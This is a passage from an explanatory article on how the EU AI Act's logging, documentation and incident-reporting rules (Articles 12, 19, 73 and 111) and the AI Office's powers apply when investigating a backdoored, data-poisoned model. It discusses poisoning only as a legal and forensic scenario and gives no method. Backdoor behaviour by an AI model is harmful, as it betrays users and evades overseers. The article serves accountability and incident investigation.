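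Six months is short for a poisoning case. If a backdoored model went into service in March and nobody discovered the backdoor until October, a company that kept logs for only the minimum period would have deleted those from March. Articles 12 and 19 also concern the running system, so they do not require anyone to keep ingestion manifests or CI/CD logs. The Act's documentation rules, which the EU has also postponed, are more useful here because they require the provider to describe where its training data came from and to keep that description for ten years.

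Article 73 covers incidents such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It therefore must report well before it could prove which data caused the incident. AI CERTs, a training company, summarises the deadlines as two days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. The provider may send an incomplete report and add to it later.

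To protect evidence, the article also requires the provider to inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. An engineer who retrains a poisoned model to fix it without first informing them could therefore breach the law as well as destroy evidence.

The July amendments did not change Article 73's starting date, which the European Commission had already told providers to expect in August 2026. But Article 111 now exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before their 2027 or 2028 date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, Article 111 means Article 73 does not yet bind the provider of any high-risk system now on sale. The Commission's final guidance on Article 73 might have settled whether this reading is right, but it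 had not appeared when FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* came out in the summer of 2026.

Other parts of the Act matter more to an investigation today. Its rules for general-purpose models already apply, and FPF notes that in November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving models that pose a systemic risk. The amendments also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. It now supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can inspect premises, copy data and order a company to keep whatever the Office considers necessary to check compliance. Such an order could cover training data and manifests, which an injured customer usually has no power to preserve.
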